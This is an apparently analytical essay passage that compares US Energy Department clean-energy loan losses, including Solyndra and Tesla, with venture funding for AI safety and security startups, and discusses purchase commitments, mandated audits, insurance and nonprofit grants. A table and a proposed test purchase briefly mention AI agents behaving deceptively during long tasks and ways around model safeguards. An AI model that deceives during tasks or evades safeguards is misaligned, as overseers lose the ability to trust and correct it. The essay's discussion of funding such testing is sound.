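By 30 September 2025, the Department of Energy had paid out $49.0 billion in loans, and its actual and expected losses were only $1.03 billion, or 2.1%, according to its *LPO Portfolio Performance Summary*. Solyndra, which became a symbol of wasteful green subsidies, accounts for about half of those losses.

The 2.1% loss rate makes the loans look slightly safer than they are, because the newest ones have had little time to fail. Losses were already about $1.03 billion in 2023, according to the Department of Energy's *LPO Annual Portfolio Status Report*, but the department had paid out only $33.3 billion by then, so the loss rate was 3.1%. The rate has fallen since because the department lent much more.

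Borrowers have also paid $6.2 billion in interest, which isn't profit because the government had to borrow the money it lent. GAO's *DOE Loan Programs* (2015), a review by Congress's auditors, gives a better measure of the cost. At the end of 2014, the department expected its first $28 billion of loans and guarantees to cost taxpayers $2.21 billion over their lifetime, or about 8 cents per dollar. Five defaults accounted for $807 million of this. By then, 21 of the 30 projects were producing power or otherwise working as intended.

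Tesla, one of the successes, borrowed $465 million in January 2010 and repaid it in full in May 2013, with about $20 million in interest, according to Fortune (2013). Tesla's early investors had made roughly 26 times their money when it listed its shares in 2010, but a lender gets back only the loan and some interest. The government would need the interest from about 25 such loans to cover its loss on Solyndra. A government that lends to risky companies should therefore expect to lose some money, and judge the programme by what all the projects achieved for that cost.

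### What AI safety companies sell

Investors have also been funding AI safety and security companies. Alice, an Israeli company, attacks AI models to find their weaknesses before release and tests the systems businesses build with them. Its clients include Anthropic and Google. Dina (2026), in *Schwartz*, reports that Alice raised $140 million in August 2026 and that estimates of its value ranged from $700 million to nearly $1 billion.

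Promptfoo, which tests business AI systems for security problems, raised $22 million in 2025 at a valuation of $119 million, according to Security Boulevard's *OpenAI Acquires Security Startup Promptfoo to Fortify AI Agents* (2026). In March 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it was buying the company and would build Promptfoo's technology into its platform for business agents. Security companies also buy such startups. For example, F5 announced in September 2025 that it would buy CalypsoAI for $180 million.

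Companies that prove software secure are raising money at an earlier stage. &Truth, founded in early 2026, raised $70 million (TrustList, *&Truth raises $70m seed to prove code safe with AI-built proofs*). London-based Sequent raised $2.2 million, partly from a fund belonging to Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic's Series A lead investor, Jaan Tallinn, backs Sequent*). Goodfire, an interpretability company, raised $50 million in April 2025 from investors including Anthropic.

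Most of these companies don't publish their revenue, so the funding mainly indicates what investors hope for. Clean-energy investors were hopeful in 2008 too.

### Who would pay for safety

A company loses money when its chatbot leaks customer data, so it has a good reason to buy protection, but much less reason to pay for work that mostly protects strangers. The ratings in this table are rough judgements.

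| Work | Who benefits most | Likely buyers without government help |
|---|---|---|
| Protecting a business's AI system from data theft | The business | Many businesses |
| Finding ways around a model's safeguards | The developer, its customers and the public | Frontier developers |
| Proving open-source software secure | Everyone who uses it | A few large users |
| Testing agents for deception during long tasks | Customers and the public | Few so far |
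| Aligning systems much more capable than today's | Everyone | Frontier developers, for the part that improves their products |

A startup may plan to earn money from the first row and spend some of it on the last. That can work, but its investors will want it to focus on what sells. A public benefit company such as &Truth must legally consider its public purpose as well as profit, which gives its directors some freedom but doesn't create customers.

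Investors' time limits are less of a problem in AI security than they were in solar manufacturing, because a testing company doesn't need a $700 million factory and can find out within a year or two whether anyone wants its product. But digital energy companies were also relatively cheap to build, and most of them still failed, which suggests that low costs mainly help investors find out sooner when a product has no buyers.

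Investors' time limits are a serious problem for alignment research that may have to wait for more capable models. Gaddy and colleagues suggest that clean energy needs investors who can wait longer, such as pension funds. These investors still want their money back eventually, so they would help a slow business more than a project with no buyer.

Safety startups may also face competition from frontier developers. Solyndra lost its advantage when the price of silicon fell, and a company that sells filters for AI models could lose its advantage just as quickly if developers include good filters at almost no cost. Anthropic's redesigned classifiers, which add only about 1% to computing costs, suggest that this could happen soon. Independent testing is less exposed to this competition because a developer can't independently assess its own model.

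Investors in a safety startup can get their money out by selling it to an AI developer, an option few clean-energy startups had. A sale may also bring the startup's tools to more customers. But when OpenAI buys a testing company, people who could have checked OpenAI's systems from outside become its employees. A government that funds such a company could require it to publish its tools, as DARPA did in its cyber contest, so that others can keep using them after a sale.

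### Creating customers for safety

Van den Heuvel and Popp found that clean-energy startups with early public money were about 21 percentage points more likely to get a first major investment. Among the startups that got one, those with early public money were no more likely to succeed than the others. ARPA-E's startups also produced more patents without clearly doing better in business. Van den Heuvel and Popp therefore want governments to create demand first and use grants to fill the remaining gaps. Governments could create demand for AI safety in several ways.

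A government could commit to buying 40 tests for deceptive behaviour a year for five years, at $250,000 each. It would spend the $50 million only if somebody delivered the tests, and a startup could show the commitment to investors. In 2009, several governments and the Gates Foundation made a similar commitment of $1.5 billion for pneumococcal vaccines.

The American energy loans provide some evidence that guaranteed customers help. GAO found that none of the 21 projects with a long-term contract to sell their output had defaulted, while all five projects that defaulted lacked one. The contracts don't fully explain the difference, since most of those 21 projects were power plants, and four of the five defaults were manufacturers of solar equipment or cars. A similar contract for AI would be hard to write because it would have to describe the product five years ahead, when today's tests may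 be useless. The contract could fix the budget and let independent experts update the requirements each year.

If the law required outside audits, developers would have to pay for them, so demand wouldn't depend on a government's annual budget. But barring developers from releasing a model until it passes an audit would be a limit on frontier AI. Developers who could choose their own auditors would prefer cheap and lenient ones. Even an honest auditor can be wrong if the company controls the information. Solyndra gave its overly optimistic sales figures to the credit-rating agency Fitch as well as to the government, according to Government Executive's *Energy Report* (2015). A regulator should therefore assign the auditors and guarantee them direct access to the model and the company's records.

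Suppose a business that uses AI agents has a 2% chance each year of a $50 million loss. Insuring against that loss would cost at least $1 million a year. If a monitoring tool halved the risk and the insurer passed on the saving, the business would save money by buying the tool at any price below $500,000 a year. This could work well for common accidents once insurers have enough data to set prices. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which raised $15 million in 2025, already combines insurance for AI agents with audits.

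Insurance works badly for catastrophes. If a developer worth $500 billion causes $5 trillion of damage, it can pay for at most a tenth of the damage before it goes bankrupt. It therefore has no financial reason to insure against the rest, or to pay for safety measures that would prevent it. Insurers also can't use past claims to price the risk of a disaster that has never happened.

**Nonprofit funding.** Grants to nonprofits best suit the work in the bottom rows of the table, because a nonprofit doesn't need to attract customers or be sold at a profit. It can spend ten years on one question and publish an answer that developers dislike. But it depends on donors, who may lose interest, and it can't use sales to tell whether its work is useful. Funders therefore need to check the results themselves, for example by having another group try to reproduce them. A developer can't buy a nonprofit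 the way OpenAI bought Promptfoo, but it can still hire the staff.
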